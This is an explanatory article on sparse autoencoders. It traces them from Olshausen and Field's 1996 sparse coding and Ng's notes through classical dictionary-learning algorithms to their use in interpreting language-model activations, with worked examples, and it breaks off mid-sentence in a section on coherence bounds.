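# Sparse autoencoders: from sparse coding and Ng's 2011 notes to feature dictionaries for frontier models

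## What is a sparse dictionary, and what is an autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to describe each input as a sum of a few items from a large set. The inputs can be patches of a photograph, snippets of sound or, in most recent work, the lists of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. The network learns the items itself by rebuilding many inputs, with a penalty for using many items at once. Researchers now use the method mainly to look inside other networks, hoping that the items will be things a person can name.

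A sparse autoencoder combines two older ideas. Its goal, to describe each input using only a few learned parts, comes from sparse dictionary learning, which goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on natural images. It pursues that goal with an autoencoder, a network that learns to output its own input. Ng (2011) taught the combination to Stanford students as a programming exercise in *Sparse autoencoder*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces today's sparse autoencoders directly to that earlier work.

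### The dictionary model

Take an input x, which is a list of n numbers. For a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, n is 100. A dictionary is a set of m vectors, each as long as the input, and each vector in it is an atom. Put the atoms side by side as the columns of a matrix D, and the model is

x ≈ Da + b

Here a is the code, a list of m coefficients giving the amount of each atom in this input. The offset b is the same for every input, so the atoms only have to describe departures from it. In full, the right-hand side is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b, where d₁ is the first atom and a₁ its coefficient. A code is sparse when nearly all of its coefficients are zero. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for current sparse autoencoders and adds the usual restriction that no coefficient is negative, so atoms can be added but not subtracted.

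Two numbers measure how busy a code is. L0 is the count of non-zero coefficients. L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Training looks for a dictionary and codes that make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

‖x − (Da + b)‖² + λ · L1(a)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is the penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight. Both terms are necessary. Without the reconstruction error, the best code for every input would be all zeros, which minimizes the penalty but retains no information about the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise explains that the reconstruction term rules out sparse labels that lose the original input. The autoencoder below shows the problem with omitting the activity penalty instead.

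Training penalizes L1, even though the aim is a small L0, because gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, as Barez and colleagues explain. Gradient descent trains a neural network by nudging every number in the direction that lowers the total loss. Shrinking a coefficient from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers L1 by 0.1 but leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

### The point (3, 3)

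An example with a two-number input can be worked by hand. Suppose the input is (3, 3), the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds three atoms of length one: the horizontal axis (1, 0), the vertical axis (0, 1), and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707).

The two axes alone would be enough to build any point in the plane, and each point would then have exactly one code. The diagonal is surplus. A dictionary with more atoms than the input has dimensions is overcomplete, and the price of the surplus is that codes stop being unique. Take 1 off each axis coefficient, put 1.41 on the diagonal, and the sum has not moved. There are infinitely many codes for (3, 3), of which these are three:

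| Code | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixture | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 | 5.41 |
| Diagonal only | 0 | 0 | 4.24 | 1 | 4.24 |

Every row rebuilds the input perfectly (up to rounding), so only the L1 penalty on activity separates them. Lowering both axis activations by 1 removes 2 from the penalty and adds back only 1.41 through the diagonal atom. The penalty falls steadily until both axis activations are zero, which leaves a single active atom at the minimum.

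If every atom has length one, a code's L1 is the distance travelled from the origin to the input, moving only along the atoms. The distance to (3, 3) is 6 going three steps east and three north, but 4.24 along the diagonal. The shortest path to (3, 0) is the horizontal axis alone, with length 3. The input (3, 1) can be reached along the two axes (3 + 1 = 4) or along the diagonal and the horizontal axis (1.41 + 2 = 3.41). Both codes have two active atoms, so their L0 is the same, but the second has a lower L1.

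The extra atoms in an overcomplete dictionary allow short descriptions of more kinds of input, even though any two of the three atoms here could reconstruct any input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same reason for having more atoms than dimensions.

L1 depends on the length of the atoms. If the diagonal atom were (300, 300), its coefficient and L1 would both be 0.01, but the description would be no shorter. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the order of the atoms is arbitrary, and that one can always stretch an atom and shrink its coefficient to match. Researchers therefore commonly fix every atom at length one. Without this constraint, Barez and colleagues point out, a network can lower its L1 penalty by enlarging the atoms while still using just as many.

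The example took the dictionary as given. In dictionary learning, the atoms are also unknown, and training adjusts them along with the codes. A diagonal atom is worth including only if enough inputs lie near the diagonal.

### Autoencoders, and how to stop them copying

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps the input to a hidden layer of numbers, and a decoder, which maps the hidden layer back to an output the same size as the input. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the output and the input. It requires no labels, because the target for each output is the input itself.

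The network could learn to just copy its input to its output. One way to prevent this is to use a narrow hidden layer. In Ng's example, the network has to reconstruct 100 pixels from 50 hidden units. It would do badly on pure noise, because it can reconstruct the pixels well only if they have some regularity, such as correlations between them.

However, a narrow layer rules out an overcomplete dictionary. In a sparse autoencoder, the hidden layer is the code and the columns of the decoder matrix are the atoms, so 50 hidden units give only 50 atoms for a 100-dimensional space. An overcomplete dictionary needs a wide layer, which makes copying easy again. With the three atoms from the example, the encoder could send the first number of the input to the horizontal unit and the second to the vertical unit, and always leave the diagonal unit at zero. The network would then perfectly reconstruct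 any input without negative numbers while learning nothing about the data.

That copying network produces the "axes only" row of the table. With a cost on activity it pays 6 for the input (3, 3), where a network that uses the diagonal pays 4.24. This is how sparsity takes over the job of the narrow layer. The limit now falls on how many units are active for any one input, and the number of units that exist can be as large as one likes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the penalty in these terms, as the thing that makes the network learn a sparse dictionary instead of a simple identity mapping. (If the inputs really did lie along the two axes, copying would be the cheapest solution. It would also be the correct one.)

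The standard encoder is very simple:

a = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The encoder subtracts the offset b from the input, then takes one weighted sum of the result for each unit, using the rows of the matrix W as weights. It adds a constant from the list c to each sum and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU produces exact zeros but lets small positive values through, so *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* treats the separate penalty on activity as necessary. Older dictionary methods have no encoder and must search for the best code for each input. The autoencoder replaces that search with a single pass through the encoder.

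### Where the inputs come from

Most recent dictionaries take their inputs from a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token. In the standard design, each of its stacked layers has two modules. The attention module moves information between tokens. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token separately by expanding its vector into a wider one, applying a function such as ReLU, and shrinking it back. Each module takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. As Barez and colleagues explain, the stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules, ignoring some rescaling steps.

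An activation is the vector that the network computes at one place for one token (the word can also mean the output of a single unit). To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a large body of text through a trained language model, record the activations at one place, such as the output of an MLP block or the residual stream after a certain layer, and use each one as an input x. The language model itself does not change. The code's length is usually a whole multiple of the activation's length. For example, if the activation has 4,096 numbers and the multiple is 8, the dictionary has 32,768 atoms. Researchers use so many atoms because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

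### Latents and features

Suvorikova and colleagues use "latent" for a component that the sparse autoencoder has learned, meaning one unit of the code together with its atom. They use "feature" for a property of the studied model that a latent may or may not capture. Anyone can list the latents of a trained autoencoder, but it takes evidence to show that a given latent matches a feature.

Much of the literature does not distinguish features from latents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model's activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Later in the same survey, however, a "dead feature" is an element of the learned dictionary that rarely or never activates, which makes it a latent. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, combines both terms by calling the code the "latent feature representation".

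Latents and features need separate names because they do not always match one to one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that each latent is specific to one feature, to keep the mathematics tractable, but acknowledges that known behaviour of sparse autoencoders violates this assumption. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that an autoencoder can score well on the usual tests while splitting one of the network's features across several latents. They also sort claims about features into six levels, from the presence of some information in the activations to an account that predicts the model's behaviour in cases the account was not fitted to. For example, if a latent is active only on French text, the activations carry information about the text's language. It is a stronger claim that the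 model uses the latent's direction to pick its next word, and supporting it requires changing the latent and checking how the output changes.

### Four assumptions

To read a trained sparse autoencoder as an inventory of what its inputs are made of, one has to grant four things.

1. Inputs are sums of parts. The formula Da + b can only add. In a photograph a near object hides a far one, and no sum of the two objects gives the right picture. Transformers look friendlier here, since the residual stream is by design a running total. But it is a total of module outputs, and it does not follow that each output is in turn a sum of meaningful directions.

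2. Few parts are active at once. The cost on activity pushes towards short descriptions whether or not the input has one. If thirty parts were really present, a strong cost would lead the autoencoder to drop some of them or merge them.

3. A simple encoder can find them. This can already fail with three atoms. For an input of two positive numbers, the cheapest exact code puts 1.41 times the smaller number on the diagonal and the remainder on one axis. A weighted sum followed by ReLU cannot compute the smaller of two numbers, so the one-pass encoder will miss the best code for some inputs even when the dictionary is perfect.

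4. The parts found are real. The diagonal atom gives the cheapest code for (3, 3), but the point may have come from one cause that raises both numbers together, or from two unrelated causes that each happened to contribute 3. A single input cannot settle which. Many inputs may, and Barez and colleagues state the general question formally: if some true dictionary generated the data through sparse codes, does training recover it, apart from the order and scale of the atoms? With synthetic data one can check, because the experimenter made the dictionary. With a language model the true features are usually unknown, and there is no answer key to hold the atoms against.

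## What did Olshausen and Field show in 1996?

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary to rebuild patches of nature photographs while keeping the codes sparse. Most of the dictionary's atoms became short, soft edges, each with its own place, angle and size.

Physiologists had already found such patterns in the brain. Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. It contains neurons called simple cells, and the pattern of light and dark that drives a cell is its receptive field. These receptive fields are localized (confined to a small region), oriented (longer in one direction) and bandpass (tuned to detail within a limited range of sizes). Several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images, but none had obtained a full set of receptive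 fields with all three properties.

### Redundancy and sparse structure

One explanation for why a visual system would use edges goes back to Barlow's *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). Barlow proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to make them less redundant while losing comparatively little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. In a photograph of a clear sky, for example, each pixel is nearly the same as its neighbour, so sending every pixel in full wastes most of the channel. Barlow worked the idea out for noiseless nerve fibres carrying all-or-nothing impulses, and called these assumptions oversimple and unproved.

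In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) concluded that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough for any one image. He measured the kurtosis of different codes on 55 calibrated natural scenes. Kurtosis is high when a coefficient is usually near zero and occasionally very large, and on the scale used here it is zero for a Gaussian. Kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

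Sparse codes are connected to redundancy through entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. The entropies of the separate coefficients add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and any excess comes from coefficients that partly predict one another. So if the code still holds all the information in the image, lowering the separate entropies reduces the overlap between coefficients. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has low entropy, so making a code sparse is one way to make its coefficients more independent.

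### Why principal components miss edges

Principal components analysis was the standard tool for removing correlations. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Olshausen and Field calculated all 64 components of 8 × 8 image patches. The components spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority look nothing like any known receptive field.

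Principal components are limited because they depend only on how pairs of pixels vary together. Pairwise correlations determine how strong each spatial frequency is in the images, but not how the waves line up, and an edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field report that noise images with the same strength at each frequency as natural images, but with randomly shifted waves, give identical-looking components. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) point out in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that an image looks like noise if you remove the alignment, but stays recognizable if you keep the alignment and equalize the strengths.

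In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) analyzed a picture of squiggly lines. They collected the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels and synthesized a new image to match, but it had no line structure. When they then matched the joint statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks, which cover a much smaller area, the synthesized image contained short oriented pieces of line.

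### The cost

The image model is the sum of atoms from the previous section, without the offset:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)

I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), and φᵢ is an atom, which the 1996 papers call a basis function. Training minimizes

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

This is the earlier training objective with a general sparseness cost S in place of L1, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, all of which favour codes that concentrate their activity in a few coefficients. For example, each form gives a lower cost to coefficients of 1.41 and 0 than to two coefficients of 1, although the sum of squares is about 2 in both cases.

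| Sparseness cost S(x) | Coefficients 1 and 1 | Coefficients 1.41 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + x²) | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| −exp(−x²) | −0.74 | −1.14 |
| x² (for comparison; not one of the three) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the absolute value, E is the L1 objective of the previous section. The three functions gave qualitatively similar results, and the dictionary in the *Nature* paper used log(1 + x²). Bergstra, Courville and Bengio note in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (2011) that this function is flat near zero, so the coefficients generally don't reach exactly zero. Unlike modern codes, the 1996 codes are therefore sparse only in the sense that most coefficients are small, and their L0, counted strictly, would be close to the maximum.

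### Two loops

Training alternates between the coefficients and the atoms. The inner loop holds the atoms fixed and finds the coefficients for one image patch. Each coefficient changes according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it settles. The number bᵢ measures how well atom i matches the patch: multiply the two pixel by pixel and add up. Cᵢⱼ is the same kind of product between atoms i and j, so it measures their overlap. S′ is the slope of the sparseness cost, and it pushes the coefficient towards zero.

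The overlap term makes the atoms compete. In the earlier example of the point (3, 3), with horizontal, vertical and diagonal atoms, the horizontal atom matches the input with strength 3 and has an overlap of 0.707 with the diagonal atom. Once the diagonal coefficient reaches 4.24, the overlap term subtracts 0.707 × 4.24 ≈ 3 from the horizontal atom's match. This cancels the upward push on the horizontal coefficient, and the sparseness cost keeps it down.

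The outer loop then adjusts the atoms, using an average over many patches:

change in φᵢ = η ⟨(I − Î) aᵢ⟩

Here Î is the reconstructed patch, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets mean an average. If the reconstruction tends to be too dark at some pixel whenever coefficient i is positive, atom i becomes brighter at that pixel. The sparseness cost doesn't appear in this rule because it depends only on the coefficients. It affects the atoms indirectly, through the coefficients computed in the inner loop. Olshausen and Field describe the result as a search for atoms whose coefficients can be made sparse with the least damage to the reconstruction. Later dictionary methods such as K-SVD kept the alternation between computing coefficients and updating atoms.

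Olshausen and Field adjusted each atom's length during training so that all coefficients kept the same variance, instead of fixing every atom at length one.

### The penalty as a prior

So far S is just a penalty that happens to work. It can also be read as a belief about how images arise, an interpretation that Olshausen and Field credit to George Harpur. Suppose that nature makes a patch by drawing each coefficient independently from some distribution P(a), adding up the atoms in those amounts, and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the patch is proportional to the probability of the patch given the code, times the prior probability of the code. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

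−log P(code | patch) = (squared error)/(2s²) − Σ log P(aᵢ) + constant

Multiplying this by 2s² gives E, with λS(aᵢ/σ) in place of −2s² log P(aᵢ). So the inner loop searches for the most probable code, and choosing a sparseness cost amounts to choosing a prior. The absolute value corresponds to a two-sided exponential distribution, and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The function −exp(−x²) corresponds to no standard distribution, and strictly speaking to no distribution over all real numbers, because the implied density levels off for large coefficients instead of falling to zero. A cost of x² would mean a Gaussian prior, and the table shows that this cost does not favor codes with few active atoms.

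This reading also shows that adding up the penalties on the coefficients is right only if the coefficients are independent. Bell and Sejnowski observe that the method does not force them to be independent, or even uncorrelated. In *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) used a Bayesian method to infer the atoms themselves and again obtained oriented, localized functions.

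### Tests with known parts

Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm on three artificial datasets whose parts they knew, because edges learned from photographs would reveal nothing about photographs if the algorithm returned edges for any input. In one dataset, each image was a sum of single pixels, switched on independently and with exponentially distributed strengths. Another used gratings, stripes that fill the whole patch. The third used overlapping Gabor functions, short stripes that fade out at the edges. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the parts of all three datasets.

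The gratings matter most here because they are not localized. The algorithm returned patch-wide stripes when the data contained them, so the small edges it finds in photographs are not built into it. But the paper shows the recovered atoms as pictures, without reporting a numerical error. Each dataset also fit the model exactly, because every image was a sparse sum of independent parts, and nobody knows whether that is true of photographs.

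### The result on photographs

Olshausen and Field used ten pictures of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They first filtered the pictures to even out the strength of the spatial frequencies, because coarse structure would otherwise dominate the squared error. The filtering also removed the finest detail. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The atoms started random and were updated after every 100 patches. They became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

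A patch of that size has 256 pixels, so a dictionary of 192 atoms is not overcomplete by pixel count. The filter had reduced the number of meaningful dimensions, but the paper doesn't give the reduced number. It presents overcompleteness as something the algorithm allows.

The atoms were oriented, and all but a few coarse ones were localized. Together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field call this reasonably similar, which is fair, although the atoms are noticeably stubbier than the receptive fields of simple cells.

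Training also made the codes sparser. Average entropy per coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The figures from before training come from the same network with random atoms and the same sparseness setting. Its inner loop had already sparsified the codes, so the rise in kurtosis comes from learning the atoms. The trained dictionary left a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

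A unit's atom is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction, whereas its receptive field describes the inputs that make it respond. To measure the receptive fields, Olshausen and Field showed the network a single spot at each position, much as a physiologist would when testing a cell. The receptive fields resembled the atoms but were somewhat more localized, because the sparseness penalty makes each unit more selective.

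### Why overcomplete codes respond nonlinearly

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied overcomplete dictionaries. The image is still a weighted sum of atoms, but the code is no longer a linear function of the image, because a sparse code uses only the atoms needed to represent the image.

The three-atom dictionary shows how this happens. With an L1 penalty and exact reconstruction, the best code for (3, 1) is 1.41 of the diagonal and 2 of the horizontal. The best code for (1, 3) is 1.41 of the diagonal and 2 of the vertical. The best code for their sum, (4, 4), is 5.66 of the diagonal and nothing else. If responses were linear, it would be the sum of the two codes, which is 2.83 of the diagonal, 2 of the horizontal and 2 of the vertical. Adding (1, 3) to (3, 1) reduces the horizontal unit's response from 2 to zero, even though the unit doesn't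 respond to (1, 3) alone.

Simple cells are roughly linear, with weak deviations. Olshausen and Field proposed overcompleteness as a possible explanation for those deviations, and derived predictions about how units should interact when an animal sees natural scenes. These predictions go further than matching the shape of receptive fields, because experimenters can test them on cells.

### From "looks like cortex" to "cortex does this"

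In their *Nature* paper, Olshausen and Field claim that preserving information and being sparse are together sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This claim is limited because, if another objective produces the same receptive fields, we can't tell from those fields which objective the cortex follows.

Bell and Sejnowski found such an objective. They used independent component analysis, which looks for a matrix of filters whose outputs are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. The filters came out localized and mostly oriented. Average kurtosis was 10.04, against 3.74 for principal components. (The value of 20 above isn't comparable, since the images and the method of coding were different.)

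Unlike sparse coding, independent component analysis in this form has as many filters as pixels, so it can't be overcomplete, and it computes each output as a plain weighted sum. But Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their version also assumes sparsely distributed components. The agreement between the two methods is therefore good evidence that edges are the sparse parts of natural images, and weaker evidence that independence and sparseness each lead to edges on their own.

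The atoms also depend on how the images are preprocessed. On their own images, Bell and Sejnowski got atoms that were oriented but not localized. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, the atoms became localized patches at several scales, like his. So any claim about what is sufficient to produce such atoms has to include the filter. Bell and Sejnowski are also cautious about the biology, because their learning rule needs information that a single synapse wouldn't have, and the route from eye to cortex is far more complicated than one matrix. The 1996 algorithm is more plausible on the first point, since each update uses only quantities available locally in the network.

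Bergstra and colleagues also criticize ordinary sparse coding for its repetition: most of the atoms it learns from photographs are the same edge at different positions, sizes and angles, and it has to learn each copy separately. They built a model that learns a single filter, then shifts, rotates and stretches it to fill the dictionary. They trained both kinds of model on 5,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On new images, their model needed about half as many coefficients as ordinary sparse coding for the same reconstruction error. A conventional dictionary of 2,000 atoms contained many copies of training images.

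This objection concerns how much data the learning takes and has little bearing on the cortex. It also relies on the researchers supplying the transformations by hand, which is easy for photographs and much harder where nobody knows what the transformations are. But it does affect how to interpret a dictionary, because nearly 200 atoms may be one kind of part sampled at nearly 200 settings rather than nearly 200 kinds of part.

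In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow gave up part of his original argument. He noted that the two human optic nerves have just over 2 million fibres, while V1 has about a billion neurons. The capacity of the representation therefore probably increases in the cortex, and since no new information is added on the way, redundancy must increase too. The argument that the brain codes economically could still have held if firing rates were very low, but Barlow found no convincing evidence that they were. He now thought that the brain should make hidden regularities explicit rather than remove them. To learn how often something happens, for instance, it helps to have units that are active for that thing and little else. An overcomplete sparse code fits this version of the theory better than it fits the 1961 version.

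In all of this work, the data are photographs and the units explain them. In later research on language models, the data are the activations of a network's units, and the dictionary is meant to explain those activations. This change removed an easy way to check the results. Anyone can see that an atom learned from photographs is an edge, and physiologists had measured real cells to compare it with. An atom learned from a language model's activations is a list of numbers that can't be interpreted by looking at it, so researchers have to work out its meaning from the texts that activate it.

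## How were dictionaries learned before autoencoders, and when do they recover the true parts?

Most later dictionary-learning methods kept the two alternating steps of Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm, finding the codes and adjusting the atoms, and were designed to improve one or the other. Engineers had already been working on finding the codes alone, because they built their dictionaries by hand, for instance by combining sine waves and short pulses in one set.

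### Finding the code for a known dictionary

Suppose the dictionary D is given and the input x is an exact sum of a few atoms. To find those atoms, one could try every atom alone, then every pair, then every triple, but 200 atoms already form about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994, *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*), so nobody expects a fast method that works for every dictionary and every input.

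*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time. The algorithm computes the match between each atom and the input (the same product as in the 1996 algorithm), then subtracts the best-matching atom, scaled by its match, from the input. It repeats this on the remainder, called the residual, until little is left.

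For the input (3, 2) and the earlier dictionary of a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal atom, the matches are 3, 2 and 3.54. Matching pursuit therefore takes 3.54 of the diagonal, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). It then needs 0.5 of the horizontal and −0.5 of the vertical, so it uses three atoms, although 2.83 of the diagonal and 1 of the horizontal would have been enough. The diagonal was a fine first choice, but matching pursuit never reduced its coefficient from 3.54 to 2.83.

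Orthogonal matching pursuit makes that correction. After each choice, it uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, leaving a residual that matches none of them. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, 1993) emphasizes this property. On (3, 2), the method finishes in two steps.

Refitting doesn't help when the algorithm picks the wrong atom. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001, reprinted from 1998) describes a signal made of two cosines with almost the same frequency. Matching pursuit starts with a frequency between the two, then adds a long series of corrections and never finds the pair. The paper also constructs a dictionary of 1,024 atoms and a signal that is the sum of ten of them. On this signal, orthogonal matching pursuit chooses all 1,014 wrong atoms before the first right one.

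Their own method, basis pursuit, optimizes over all the atoms at once. Among the codes that reproduce the input exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest L1 norm. Writing each coefficient as a difference of two non-negative numbers, a = u − v, turns this into a linear program, a type of problem that mathematicians had been solving since the 1940s. Minimizing L1 then means minimizing the sum of all the u's and v's, subject to linear equations. Linear programs of this form have a solution with at most n non-zero values, where n is the number of dimensions of the input. Basis pursuit separates the two cosines correctly, but it requires a lot of computation. For a signal of 8,192 samples and one of the standard dictionaries, the linear program had 212,992 unknowns.

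Real inputs are rarely exact sums of a few atoms. For noisy data, Chen and colleagues trade squared error against L1, which gives the objective from the start of the report. With a factor of ½ for convenience, it is

½‖x − Da‖² + λ · L1(a)

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes this by repeating one simple update:

a ← shrink(a + t · Dᵀ(x − Da), tλ)

Here x − Da is the residual, and multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its match with every atom. The update adds a fraction t of each match to the corresponding coefficient. The shrink function then moves every coefficient towards zero by tλ, and sets it to exactly zero if its magnitude was smaller than that. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that if the dictionary has only n atoms, all at right angles, one such step with t = 1 gives the solution.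 The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be at right angles, so the update has to run many times.

The input (3, 3) shows the atoms competing. With t = ½ and λ = 1, starting from zero:

| After step | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2.55 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 3.24 |

All three atoms match the input, so the first step activates all of them. The diagonal's coefficient then grows while the axes' coefficients fall, reaching zero at step 15. The diagonal's final coefficient is 3.24 rather than the 4.24 that would rebuild the input exactly, because the L1 penalty also reduces the coefficients of atoms that belong in the code. This underestimate is called shrinkage.

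FISTA, a faster 2009 version of ISTA, starts each update from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. Both algorithms need only multiplications by D and its transpose, which helps with large dictionaries. Bruckstein and colleagues consider orthogonal matching pursuit impractical for very large problems because it must handle atoms individually.

### Updating the atoms

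Now suppose the codes are known and the atoms are not. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of a matrix A. The dictionary with the smallest total squared error is then the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem:

D = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The method of optimal directions, from 1999, uses this formula to compute the best dictionary for the current codes, rescales every atom to length one, and then computes the codes again. Olshausen and Field instead changed the dictionary by a small step after each batch of patches.

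K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one atom at a time. It collects the inputs whose codes use that atom and subtracts what all the other atoms contribute to them. It then uses the singular value decomposition (the SVD in its name) to find the single direction, with one coefficient per input, that best fits the remainder. The update changes the atom and its coefficients together, but coefficients that were zero stay zero, so the codes can't become less sparse.

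Both methods go through the whole dataset before each change to the dictionary. Online dictionary learning, published by Mairal and co-authors in 2009, updates the atoms after each small batch of inputs. It keeps running totals of AAᵀ and XAᵀ, which contain all the information about past inputs that the least-squares problem requires. These totals take up the same amount of memory no matter how many inputs have been processed.

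Before writing his notes on sparse autoencoders, Ng worked on the same problem with Lee, Battle and others. Their 2006 paper, *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, introduced faster methods for both finding the codes and learning the dictionary. The L1 penalty is hard to minimize only because of its absolute values. If one knew which coefficients were positive, negative or zero, each absolute value could be replaced by the coefficient, its negative or zero, and a formula would give the answer. Feature-sign search, their method for finding the codes, therefore guesses the signs, solves the problem with those signs, and revises the guess if a coefficient crosses zero on the way. Every step lowers the objective and there are finitely many sign patterns, so the algorithm must reach the best code. On (3, 3), with the same penalty as in the table, it guesses that only the diagonal has a positive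 coefficient and gets 3.24 at once.

To find the atoms, Lee and colleagues limit the length of each one and solve an equivalent problem with one unknown per atom, so a dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 unknowns instead of a million. The solution is the least-squares formula above with an extra positive number added for each atom that would otherwise be too long.

They compared solvers on image patches of 196 pixels and a dictionary of 512 atoms. Feature-sign search coded 100 patches in 2.2 seconds, while the solver of Chen and colleagues took 89 seconds. Learning a dictionary from 1,000 patches took 260 seconds, compared with about 1,090 seconds when gradient descent was used to learn the atoms. The extra speed allowed larger overcomplete dictionaries, in which some units responded less when a bar grew too long or a pattern surrounded their receptive field. Neurons in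 V1 do the same, and Olshausen and Field had proposed this kind of non-linear interaction as a test of overcompleteness.

In practice, these alternating algorithms can all end at different solutions depending on where they start. With the L1 penalty, each job alone is convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in, but the two together are not convex. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that allowing enough atoms can make the joint problem convex, but he needs N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N inputs, or 500,500 for 1,000 patches. Even then, checking whether a candidate solution satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

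### When only one sparse code exists

The point (3, 1) has three different codes with two atoms each: the two axes, the diagonal with the horizontal, and the diagonal with a negative amount of the vertical. No algorithm can determine from the point alone which code produced it. The point (3, 3) has only one code with a single atom. Whether a code is unique depends on how many atoms it takes before one of them is a linear combination of the others.

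If two different codes give the same input, their difference is a combination of atoms that adds up to zero. If the smallest set of atoms that can cancel this way has s members, the two codes must have at least s non-zero coefficients between them. A code with fewer than s/2 active atoms is therefore sparser than any other code for the same input. In the three-atom dictionary s is 3, so this guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom.

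Computing s for a large dictionary is as hard as the original problem, so theorists use a cruder measure. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles and 1 if two of them point the same way or in opposite directions. When all overlaps are at most μ, it takes at least 1 + 1/μ atoms to cancel out. This leads to the condition of Donoho and Elad: a code with k active atoms is the unique sparsest code if

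k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both find that code under the same condition. Bruckstein and colleagues give a short argument for orthogonal matching pursuit. Let c be the largest coefficient. Its atom matches the input with strength at least c(1 − μ(k − 1)), because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce the match by at most cμ. An inactive atom matches with strength at most cμk. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when the condition holds, so the algorithm then picks an active atom. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

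How far does this reach in a dictionary of realistic size? Take 768 dimensions, as in some smaller language models, and 3,072 atoms. With so many atoms, some have to overlap. The Welch bound says that m atoms in n dimensions have a coherence of at least

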